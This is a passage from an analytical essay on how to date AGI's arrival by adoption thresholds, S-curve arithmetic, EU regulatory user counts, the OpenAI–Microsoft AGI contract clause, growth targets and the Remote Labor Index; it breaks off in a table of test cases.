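With ChatGPT, most of the delay came from deciding whether the law covered it. The October 2025 figure was more than two and a half times the threshold, yet the Commission took another ten months to act. As Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) describes, the open question was whether software that writes its own answers, instead of returning a list of links, is a "search engine". The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to queries by searching the web,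 among other things. So even with an exact number in the law, officials still had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT was. With AGI, they would first have to agree on whether the system was AGI, which would surely take longer.

Roblox, a gaming platform, declared 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, so a slightly different way of removing duplicate accounts might have kept it below. A service can also lose its status later, which makes sense for a duty that depends on current reach. The video site Stripchat lost its status in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

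Companies also have reasons to report different numbers to different audiences. A developer may want to tell investors that it has a billion users, but it gains nothing from giving regulators a high count that brings audits and risk assessments. OpenAI warns that its European figure is only for complying with the act and "should not be relied upon or used for other purposes." If AGI's arrival triggered new duties for a company, or released it from old ones, the company's own user count would be a poor way to date that arrival.

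The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a much smaller number. It lets the Commission designate a general-purpose AI model as posing "systemic risk" based on criteria that include the computing power used in training, benchmark results and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The act presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, about 0.03 percent of the EU's more than 30 million businesses.

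As worded, this presumption requires only that the businesses have access to the model, with no minimum level of use. A developer that already had 10,000 registered European business customers could meet it on the day it gave them a new model, before any of them had tried it. That helps a regulator who wants to examine a model early, but the presumption would be nearly useless as a test of common use.

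| Rule | Number | Counted in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griliches | 10 percent of the ceiling | Corn acreage | To separate late supply from slow acceptance |
| Jovanovic and Rousseau | 1 percent in the median sector | Horsepower or capital | To compare two technological eras |
| Golder and Tellis | No fixed share (1.7 percent on average) | Growth in sales | To help managers foresee take-off |
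| Agarwal and Bayus | No fixed share | Sales | To explain why take-off comes when it does |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million a month, about 10 percent | People in the EU | To put extra duties on services with wide reach |
| AI Act | 10,000, about 0.03 percent | Businesses in the EU | To help identify models that pose systemic risk |

### Applying the rules to AGI

These numbers are all far below half. Researchers dating a technology's beginning chose shares of 10 percent or less, and they considered the technology well established by the time most people had it. Jovanovic and Rousseau, for example, say the electrification era ended around 1929, when nearly 70 percent of American households had electricity. Saying that AGI "arrives" only when most people use it would therefore give the word a quite different meaning from the one it has in this literature. It is reasonable to ask when most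 people will use AGI, but "saturation" or "maturity" would be a better name for that point.

These numbers are hard to apply to AGI. Griliches could count acres because a field held either hybrid or ordinary corn, and the buyer was clearly the farmer. With AGI, as with today's chatbots and built-in AI, the product and the user would both be harder to identify. Acreage also measured how much farmers relied on hybrids better than a count of farmers would have. Almost no farmer planted only hybrids the first time they tried them, so the share of farmers who had tried hybrids was higher than the share of land planted with them. Similarly, the share of workers who use AI now exceeds the share of working hours spent using it.

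A take-off rule needs AGI sales to be recorded separately from sales of other products. If a developer upgraded an existing chatbot to AGI overnight, the number of subscriptions might not change, and there would be no take-off to detect. The rule would work better for an AGI sold on its own, such as a digital employee with its own monthly price. Even then, revenue might jump only because the developer had raised the price, so the rule would have to be based on the number of digital employees or the hours they worked.

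The 1 percent rule for computers could miss rented AGI because it counts equipment and software that firms own. A firm that rents an AGI by the hour would normally record the fee as a running cost. An accountancy practice could therefore hand most of its work to a rented system and have no more computer capital than before.

Griliches's ceiling is even harder to apply to AGI, because nobody knows how much work people will eventually give to it. If the ceiling is 80 percent of desk work, a threshold of 10 percent of the ceiling is 8 percent of desk work. If customers, unions and licensing boards keep the ceiling at 20 percent, the threshold is only 2 percent. Two observers could therefore agree on the present facts but disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because one expected it to eventually do more of the work. A fixed share of all desk work avoids this problem but ignores differences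 between fields where AGI could do nearly everything and fields where the law will always reserve most jobs for people.

His way of checking the number is still worth copying. He compared the date when farmers used hybrids with the date when hybrids first won in local trials, so he could tell a region without good seed from a region that was slow to plant it. The same could be done for AGI one industry at a time. Suppose a system first beats experienced staff in trials at insurers in 2030 and in trials at hospitals in 2036. If insurers reach 10 percent use in 2032 and hospitals in 2038, both took two years, and it would be unfair to call the hospitals resistant to change. A single national date would hide the gap between the industries, just as a single American date for hybrid corn would have hidden the twelve years between Iowa and Georgia.

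The median is also worth keeping, since the "general" in AGI suggests use across many kinds of work. Imagine an economy with ten industries, where AGI does 50 percent of the work in software, 10 percent in consulting and 0.5 percent in each of the other eight. The simple average is 6.4 percent, but the median is 0.5 percent, so AGI would not have arrived under a 1 percent rule. This seems right, because a system used mainly by programmers is not yet a general part of business. But the result depends on how statisticians draw the boundaries between industries. If they split software and consulting into five industries each, there would be 18 industries, and the median would rise to 10 percent even if AGI use stayed the same.

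## How the chosen share moves the date

Even if everyone agreed on which system is AGI, how often a person has to use it and which group to count, they would still have to choose what share of that group must use it. Raising that share from 10 to 50 percent could delay arrival by less than three years or by eleven, depending on how fast use spreads.

### The S-curve

The share of people who use a new technology often rises slowly at first, speeds up until about half of the eventual users have it, and then slows down as fewer remain to be won over. On a graph this makes an S. The usual formula for it, the logistic curve, needs three numbers: the ceiling L, the speed k, and the midpoint m, which is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. At time t,

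share = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

To turn this into a date, it helps to compare the people who already use the technology with those who eventually will but don't yet. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends this ratio for studying how sources of power spread, because on a logistic curve it grows exponentially. The derivation takes three steps:

1. When the share is p, the ratio of users to future users is p / (L − p).
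2. On the curve, this ratio equals exp(k(t − m)). It is 1 at the midpoint, and it grows by the same factor every year.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives t = m + (1/k) ln(p / (L − p)).

If everyone eventually uses the technology (L = 1), the ratio of users to non-users is 1 to 99 at a 1 percent share and 1 to 9 at 10 percent, an elevenfold increase. Going from 10 to 50 percent takes a further ninefold increase. At k = 0.8 a year, the ratio multiplies by about 2.2 annually, so the first step takes 3.0 years and the second takes 2.7. At k = 0.2, the ratio grows by only 22 percent a year, and the steps take 12 and 11 years.

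| Threshold | Years after 1 percent, k = 0.8 | k = 0.5 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| 50 percent | 5.7 | 9.2 | 23.0 |
| 90 percent | 8.5 | 13.6 | 34.0 |

These are original calculations from the formula using illustrative speeds, not published forecasts. Some real technologies have spread faster than these speeds, and others slower. Hybrid corn rose from 6 to 90 percent of Iowa's acreage in five years, which implies a k of about 1, or in Griliches's terms, a rise from 12 to 88 percent in four years. Anthropic (2025) reports that AI took two years to reach adoption rates that the internet took about five to reach. If both started from the same share, AI's k was about two and a half times the internet's.

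Estimates of k, the speed of adoption, vary widely for AI. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, got 0.13 from job advertisements and 0.25 from a survey of companies, while a consultancy's projection for AI agents in business software implied about 2.1. Going from 10 to 50 percent would take 17 years at the lowest of these speeds and about one year at the highest. In their own projections for 236 occupations, 2.5 percent would face at least a moderate risk of displacement in the San Francisco Bay Area by 2027 if k were 0.40, compared with 87.3 percent if k were 1.20. Forecasters who argue about whether to use 10 or 50 percent may therefore be overlooking a larger disagreement about speed.

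### How precisely anyone can date a threshold

A survey error shifts the estimated date more where the curve is flatter. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the curve's slope at share p is k × p × (1 − p). At k = 0.8, the share rises by 7.2 points a year when it is at 10 percent and by 20 points a year when it is at 50 percent. A 5-point survey error therefore shifts the estimated date of the 10 percent threshold by about 0.7 years (5 / 7.2) and that of the 50 percent threshold by 0.25 years. At k = 0.2, the shifts grow to 2.8 years and one year.

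This favors 50 percent only if surveys are off by the same number of points at every level. Some miss a fraction of users instead. Microsoft's estimate for the United States, for example, was about half of what Bick and colleagues found. A survey that counts only half of all users will show 10 percent when the true share is 20 percent, so at k = 0.8 it will reach 10 percent a year late. It will never show 50 percent, because that would require everyone to be a user.

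In the Census Bureau's survey of American firms, for example, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. With a ceiling of 100 percent, that implies a k of about 0.5 and a slope of 4.5 points a year at the 10 percent mark. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted straight lines to the same series and got 4.4 points a year from August 2024. At either rate, a 5-point error would shift the date by a little over a year.

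The bureau's change of wording in November 2025 had a larger effect, raising the measured share from about 10 to 17 percent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). At k = 0.5, going from 10 to 17 percent takes 1.2 years, so under the new wording firms would have passed 10 percent around September 2024 instead of September 2025.

European surveys list eight kinds of AI and ask firms whether they use any of them. The St. Louis Fed economists projected that, by a measure this broad, 34 percent of American firms would have counted as AI users in early 2025. If adoption had grown at the same speed before then, it would have passed 10 percent in about January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Adoption probably grew more slowly in those years, so the date would be earlier still. The wording of the question can therefore move the date of a 10 percent threshold by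 more than three and a half years, about as much as raising the threshold to 40 percent would.

### Thresholds above the ceiling

If only 45 percent of people ever use AGI, use will never reach a 50 percent threshold. A threshold just below the ceiling takes longer to reach, and its date is more sensitive to survey error. At k = 0.8, use takes 2.2 years to go from 10 to 40 percent if the ceiling is 100, but 4.2 years if the ceiling is 45. With the lower ceiling, the share is growing by less than 4 points a year when it reaches 40 percent, so a 5-point survey error shifts the date by 1.4 years.

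Setting the threshold as a fraction of the ceiling, as Griliches did, would solve this problem. Half of a 45 percent ceiling is 22.5 percent, which use would reach at the midpoint of its curve. But this requires knowing the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from early data. The Census figures above fit a ceiling of 100 percent with k at about 0.50 just as well as a ceiling of 45 percent with k at about 0.55. For September 2026, the two curves give 15.5 and 14.9 percent, a difference that few surveys could detect. Yet only the first curve ever reaches half of all firms, which it does by early 2030.

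Fitting the curve by computer doesn't solve the problem. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a study that fitted 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random errors. The review warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve too early and too low, and advises forecasters to prefer the fit with the highest ceiling. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) adds that new capabilities raise the ceiling while adoption is still under way, which is another reason to expect estimates to be too low. Its model therefore stacks three S-curves, one for each wave of AI.

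Ceilings moved even for hybrid corn. In 1957 Griliches put Louisiana's ceiling at 53 percent, but three years later he expected the South as a whole to level off at roughly 70 to 80 percent. He noted that better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise a ceiling, though a constant ceiling fitted the data well almost everywhere. Changes in a different technology can also move a ceiling. In *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, Knudson (1991) found that a flexible ceiling fitted the spread of short-stemmed wheat in the United States better than a fixed one, and that improvements in fertilizer mattered for that spread.

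For AGI, the equivalent of fertilizer might be cheap robots or a change in liability law. Suppose statisticians estimate a ceiling of 40 percent and announce in 2033 that AGI has arrived because 20 percent of people, half the ceiling, use it. If robots then raise the ceiling to 80 percent, the threshold becomes 40 percent, and the statisticians have to withdraw their announcement. A threshold relative to the ceiling is useful to a historian, who can see where the curve flattened, but a contract that needs a date in 2033 should use a fixed share.

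### A low, middle or high share

People who favor a low share, between 1 and 10 percent, can argue that the threshold only has to show that AGI has left the experimental stage, as Griliches's 10 percent did for hybrid corn. A low share also gives the earliest warning, which a labor ministry or trade union would want, and is the least likely to exceed the ceiling on adoption.

A very low share of users is hard to measure. In a survey of 1,000 people, 1 percent is ten people, and chance alone could easily change that count to six or fourteen. A technology may also reach a low share long before it has any wider effect. Around 1900, electricity lit 3 percent of American homes and drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which draws on the economic historian Paul David. Both figures took about two more decades to reach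 half.

An early start also doesn't guarantee heavy use later. *If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) examined 25 major technologies over two centuries. Poor countries' lag behind rich ones in adopting new technologies shrank, but the gap in how widely those technologies eventually spread grew. By a 1 percent threshold, poor countries would seem to be catching up, even as they fell further behind in long-run use.

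Half is the natural choice for anyone who thinks "arrived" should mean that the typical person or firm uses AGI. The adoption curve is also steepest there if its ceiling is near 100 percent. The history of electrification offers some support too. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power in the United States rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. In that decade manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5 percent a year, after some thirty years of growth below 1 percent.

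But David and Wright also credit the end of mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages that were 50 to 70 percent higher in real terms than a decade before, and heavy investment in new plants. Many older factories had only added electric motors to their existing machinery. The larger gains came when firms built single-story factories in which every machine had its own motor. Reaching half of factory power therefore did not trigger the gains, and a share of factory power is a different measure from a share of people. Half of all people could be using AGI while most of them were still adding it to their old ways of working, as the older factories did with motors.

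A high share, say 90 percent, makes sense for decisions that would hurt whoever is left out. For example, a tax office that wanted to accept returns only from AI agents should wait until nearly everyone has one. But 90 percent is a poor general definition of arrival. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes as long as going from 1 to 10, and a modest number of people who refuse to use AGI on principle could keep it from ever counting as arrived.

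Ten percent therefore seems the best single threshold for when AGI has become established, provided the survey is large and its wording stays the same. Fifty percent marks the later point at which AGI has become normal.

### Why 10 percent and not 9?

Nobody can give a good reason why AGI should count as having arrived at 10 percent of users but not at 9. If 9 percent is enough, 8 should be too, and the same reasoning continues down to a single customer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces this puzzle, named after the Greek word for a heap, to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to make a heap, so it appears to follow that a million grains are not a heap either.

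A difference of one percentage point in the chosen share hardly matters. At k = 0.8, use grows from 9 to 10 percent in less than two months, and even at k = 0.2 it takes only seven. Vagueness about the share matters when one person means 5 percent and another means 50.

One is to stipulate a line, as the law does when it lets people vote at 18. Citizens don't suddenly acquire judgment on their eighteenth birthday, but election officials need a rule they can apply, and so do people who make bets or contracts about AGI. Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that words like "heap" already have exact boundaries, which speakers fix by how they use the words. But they also hold that nobody can find out where those boundaries are, so their view won't help anyone settle a bet even if it is right.

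Another approach is to give a band of dates. This resembles supervaluationism, the view that a vague statement is true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Suppose the reasonable thresholds for AGI run from 5 to 50 percent. Then "AGI has arrived" is false while the share is below 5 percent, true once it reaches 50 percent, and neither in between. The band lasts 3.7 years at k = 0.8 and 14.7 years at k = 0.2. It would be true that AGI arrived on some day within the band, but not true of any particular day. A band reflects the vagueness better than a single date does, but it can't settle a contract that falls due within it, and people can still question why it starts at 5 percent rather than 4.

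The remaining option is to name several thresholds and date each one. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) does something like this with a mathematical model in which AGI becomes steadily more capable and cheaper. Partial substitution begins when replacing a unit of labor with AGI costs the same as the wage. Near-complete substitution comes when AGI can do 99 percent of labor tasks, and Song gives a separate date for when firms have handed over 99 percent.

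In the model, firms close the gap between what AGI could do and what it is doing at a steady rate, multiplied by a factor that rises from near 0 to near 1 as AGI becomes cheaper than labor. Song works one example in model time, which starts at zero and has no link to calendar years:

| Event | Model time | Tasks AGI could do | Tasks AGI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost equals the wage | 31.2 | 90 percent | 16 percent |
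| AGI could do 99 percent of tasks | 39.7 | 99 percent | 88 percent |
| AGI does 99 percent of tasks | 49.0 | over 99.9 percent | 99 percent |

Use climbs from 16 to 88 percent in 8.5 units of time and then takes another 9.3 to reach 99. Setting the final threshold at 88 percent instead of 99 would therefore move the date 9.3 units earlier, in the same economy with the same machines. Song also lets the ceiling, L, rise over time, which is more realistic than keeping it fixed.

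Song chose the inputs for illustration and assumed that AGI would eventually be able to do practically everything, so the numbers are not useful as a forecast. The paper's main argument, that profits fall toward zero as AGI replaces workers, depends on the Marxian premise that only human labor creates new value. The equations for the threshold dates don't use that premise, so readers who reject it can still use the thresholds.

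Naming several thresholds is the best of the three answers for public discussion. People learn more from "AGI took hold in 2033 and became normal in 2036" than from either date alone, and this wording avoids a dispute over which event counts as arrival. Someone still has to choose a number for each threshold.

### When the curve fails

The calculations above assume that use rises smoothly, but it often doesn't. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (2006), Comin, Hobijn and Rovito fitted logistic curves to 5,700 technology-country pairs and judged 3,507 of the fits poor. In 210 cases, the fitted curve put the start of adoption before the technology was invented.

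Most of the measures Comin and colleagues used counted how much people used a technology, such as kilometers flown or card payments per person, rather than how many people used it. These amounts have no natural ceiling, since someone who already flies can always fly more. Comin and colleagues accept that S-curves have worked well for shares of users. The formula is therefore safer to use for the share of people who use AGI than for the hours of work it does per person.

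AGI adoption could also depart from the curve for reasons specific to AGI. If a developer upgraded a popular chatbot to AGI overnight, the share of users might jump from zero to 12 percent in a week. Adoption would cross the 1 and 10 percent thresholds within the same week, while 50 percent might still be years away. A ban could cut the share to zero just as suddenly, and nobody could predict that from an estimate of k.

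Use can also fall without a ban. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models technologies that depend on one another and finds that growth can stall, restart and run in cycles of boom and bust. Suppose the share of people using AGI passes 10 percent in March 2031, drops to 7 percent that autumn as disappointed firms cancel their contracts, and passes 10 percent for good in 2034. AGI arrived in 2031 if the first crossing counts, but in 2034 if the share has to stay above 10 percent for a full year, and nobody could confirm the later date until 2035.

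## Profits, work done and growth as thresholds

A billion people may use an AGI without its developer making any money or its users getting much more done. Some definitions therefore replace the number of users with an economic measure: the developer's profits, world economic growth, or the share of paid work that AI does. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly included a profit figure, and billions of dollars came to depend on it.

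### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed the money for computing but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2019). The announcement described AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract became public only as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It instead defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). A system that outdid people at most clerical and sales work, but was no world expert in anything, could have met the contract's definition and failed the announcement's.

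OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI. If it did, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a profit threshold in 2023. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI had given investors. By that account, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim, about $100 billion. This threshold supplemented the test of doing most valuable work, according to The Decoder's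 *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

The $100 billion was a cap on investors' returns, so it had no particular connection with intelligence. If the same investors had put in twice as much money on the same terms, the AGI threshold would have doubled for the same software. The cap also rose. According to testimony in the Musk trial, reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026), Microsoft's own target was $92 billion on an investment of $13 billion, rising by 20 percent a year from 2025. After four increases it would be about $191 billion (92 × 1.2⁴). If the AGI threshold followed the cap, as the reported wording suggests, a system that qualified in 2025 might no longer have qualified a few years later.

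In October 2025 the two companies signed a new agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, as Microsoft (2025) announced. Verification would end several things:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and the exclusive place of its cloud service, Azure, in selling access to OpenAI's models to developers.
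- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. The announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition and the process remained the same.

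They changed the terms two months later, on 27 April. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, both read this as the end of the AGI clause. GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

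They are probably right, though the April announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the research methods. Because it omits the methods, the panel might in principle still have some authority over them.

### Who wanted an early declaration

OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column written before the April terms. With a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft $10 billion less if the panel had verified AGI a year earlier. Microsoft would have lost that income but recovered perhaps $2.7 billion through the value of its roughly 27 percent stake in OpenAI. An extra year without AGI was therefore worth around $7.3 billion to Microsoft, before counting its exclusive rights.

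The two companies' opinions about AGI matched these interests. In 2025, OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark and his company pushed to remove the clause, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get*. Both sides may have been sincere, but a panel would have needed a much more exact definition than "most economically valuable work" to prevent years of legal dispute.

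Other industries have had this problem. Reuters compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Such bonds have since moved toward triggers anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotechnology firms likewise often promise to pay extra if American regulators approve a drug by a certain date.

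The April terms instead made the date of AGI mostly irrelevant to the payments. OpenAI owes the same percentage with or without AGI, so neither company gains much from arguing about when it arrives. The Information put the cap on the payments at $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

### Able to earn and having earned

The 2023 wording, as reported, required systems with the ability to generate the profits, but summaries often leave out the word "ability". The Decoder, for example, wrote that the systems "need to generate" the profits. Systems could meet one of these tests years before the other.

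Suppose OpenAI finishes a system in January 2030 that could replace a large part of the world's office staff, then earns annual profits of $10 billion, $20 billion, $30 billion and $40 billion, for a total of $100 billion by the end of 2033. Under the ability test, AGI could date from January 2030, if the board's forecast was good enough. Under the profit test, it dates from almost four years later.

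The ability test is closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it relies partly on the board's financial forecast. A laboratory test cannot settle whether a system can earn $100 billion, because that depends on its price, competitors' prices, the cost of electricity and whether governments allow its sale. If a rival released an equally good system for free, the first system would lose the ability to earn that much, even though its software had not changed.

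Past earnings are easier to check than ability, and a test based on them would have been much safer for Microsoft because the $100 billion would have had to be earned first. Under the ability test, OpenAI could have declared AGI before its investors had received any of that money.

For several years there was little progress on either test. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in June 2026, when investors valued the company at $852 billion, it was still losing more money than it made. Such losses show that the earnings test was a long way from being met, but not that a system lacks the ability to make a profit, because a company may be spending everything it earns on the next model.

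The threshold was also a total, and the wording that The Information reported set no time limit. A firm that made $5 billion a year from chatbots would reach $100 billion after twenty years, even if the chatbots never improved. An annual figure would prevent this, although choosing $20 billion or $100 billion a year would be as arbitrary as choosing any share of users.

### Amazon's $35 billion

AGI reportedly came up again in early 2026, in negotiations between OpenAI and Amazon. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (25 February 2026) relayed a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO) of its shares.

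The companies signed two days later. Amazon filed the commitment letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026), with the US securities regulator but blacked out parts of it. Under the letter, OpenAI can send a "Mandatory Funding Notice", after which Amazon has five business days to buy all the remaining shares. The public copy does not show what entitles OpenAI to send the notice. One of the conditions for payment appears only as "Specified Event(s)", followed by a blank. The second trigger, a public listing, is given in full.

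Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire, which quoted the interview, took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause like Microsoft's. But Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, so his answer doesn't rule out the payment described in press reports, which would start when AGI is reached.

Amazon has since paid the whole sum. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after June, although OpenAI had not gone public. Amazon's filing did not identify the milestones that released the money.

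Amazon's purchase of the remaining shares doesn't show that OpenAI had secretly met a test of AGI. The February letter also allows Amazon to buy them at any time before a listing, so it may simply have wanted them sooner. Or the hidden event may have been something else, such as a revenue target or a regulator's approval. If it was AGI, the incentives were in one respect the reverse of Microsoft's, because declaring AGI would bring in the investor's money. OpenAI therefore had a $35 billion incentive to declare it before the commitment expired at the end of 2028.

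### Ten percent growth

In February 2025 Nadella called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to credit itself with an AGI milestone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Reuters summarizes his view as being that the real measure of success would be the world economy growing at 10 percent. Nadella had an interest in this too, since the old clause was then in force and such a distant threshold would have preserved Microsoft's rights for a long time. The idea still deserves attention because growth is hard to fake and would matter to people who never use AI.

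World output normally grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. At 10 percent, Nadella's benchmark, it doubles in a little over seven. Defining transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration in growth sets a much higher threshold of about 30 percent, at which output doubles every two years and eight months. If growth rose from 3 percent by one percentage point each year, the economy would reach Nadella's benchmark after seven years and the tenfold one after 27.

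An older definition of transformative AI is AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A high growth threshold fits this definition poorly. The Industrial Revolution took generations to change how people lived, and Britain's economy probably grew by no more than 2 or 3 percent a year during it, so a 10 percent growth threshold would have missed it.

A growth rate measures speed, but people also care about the total change. If AGI raised world output 50 percent above what it would otherwise have been over twenty years, the gain would be enormous. But it would add only about 2 percentage points a year (1.5^(1/20) ≈ 1.02), so growth would be around 5 percent and would never meet Nadella's benchmark.

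Work that AI cannot do would slow growth further. Suppose half of the economy is office work and half is physical work such as building, nursing and farming, and the physical half keeps growing at 3 percent. For the whole economy to grow at 10 percent, the office half must grow at 17 percent. As office work becomes cheap, people may also spend more on physical work, which would give its slower growth more weight in the total. An AGI that cannot do physical work could therefore be used in every office in the world while growth stayed below 10 percent.

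A recession can produce the opposite error, because an economy that shrinks by 10 percent one year and fully recovers the next grows by 11 percent in the second year. One could require average growth of 10 percent over five years, but then nobody could confirm that AGI had arrived until five years after the boom began.

Some economists look for earlier and broader signs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks twelve aggregate measures that might show AI transforming the economy. As of May 2026, seven of them showed no evidence of it. Someone using several indicators is less likely to mistake an economic recovery for a transformation than someone using a single growth rate. But the indicators can date AGI's commercial arrival only if somebody decides in advance how many of the twelve have to change, and by how much.

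### The share of paid work

The share of paid work that AI does is probably the closest economic quantity to the usual definitions of AGI, most of which are about work. It is also the hardest to define, because measuring it in hours gives a different answer from measuring it in dollars.

Total human wages are around $50 trillion a year, the figure Patel uses. If an AGI takes over tasks for which employers used to pay $5 trillion, and charges $250 billion for them, it does 10 percent of the world's paid work, measured in dollars at the old wages. But it accounts for only about 0.6 percent of what employers now spend on human and AGI labor combined (0.25 / 45.25). Charging less for the same work would shrink this second share, so a developer that cut its prices would move further from a threshold based on current spending.

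Valuing tasks at their old wages avoids this but requires a fixed list of tasks, which goes out of date. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, so machines passed 50 percent of a task list from that year long ago, even though farm machinery isn't AGI. If statisticians keep updating the list, it will give more weight to tasks an AGI does badly, because people who lose work to the AGI will move into those tasks. That could keep the AGI's share low for decades. Fixing the list at 2025, as LEAP does with its human professionals, seems a sensible compromise for the next twenty years or so.

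No official statistic measures this share. The closest measure is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed. It consists of 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good.

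The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, or about 38 of the 240 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder put the figure at 16.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since, so the best rate is presumably higher now.

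This is a sixfold rise in about nine months. The index measures what an agent could do under test, with up to 24 hours for each project and no client who had to accept the result, so the score does not mean that AI does 16 percent of freelance work. The average project was worth $600, and the Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each attempt. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), more than the freelancer's fee. Most attempts used less than that, but somebody would also have to check the results to find the roughly one in six that were acceptable.

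The Center's attempt to automate the judging shows that scores produced without human judges can mislead. It adjusted its automated judge until the average score matched the human verdicts on older models, but the judge then scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9 percent when people gave it 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was badly malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice.

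The choice of projects also affects the result. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* notes that OpenAI's benchmark of remote work gives dramatically different results from the Center's, depending on the content and context of the tasks. Even a perfect index of freelance projects would leave out most employment, because jobs such as receptionist or head teacher seldom consist of briefs with deadlines and files to deliver.

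To turn the index into a measure of work done, researchers could draw a random sample of jobs that clients paid for last month and find out whether people or AI did them. Freelancers who use AI might not admit it, because clients would ask for a discount. The researchers would also have to decide how much of a job the AI did when a person corrected its draft. Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that employment trends across occupations were associated with the use of AI to automate tasks, but not with its use to assist people. A threshold for work done by AI should therefore count mainly the work that people hand over to it.

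### Four difficult cases

Each of these thresholds can give the wrong answer. The following table applies them, along with a user-share threshold, to four imaginary cases. "Profit" means that one developer has actually earned $100 billion, and "growth" means world economic growth of 10 percent a year.

| Case | Profit | Growth | Share of paid work | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow product earns $100 billion | Met, wrongly | Not met | Not met | Not met, since the product is not AGI |
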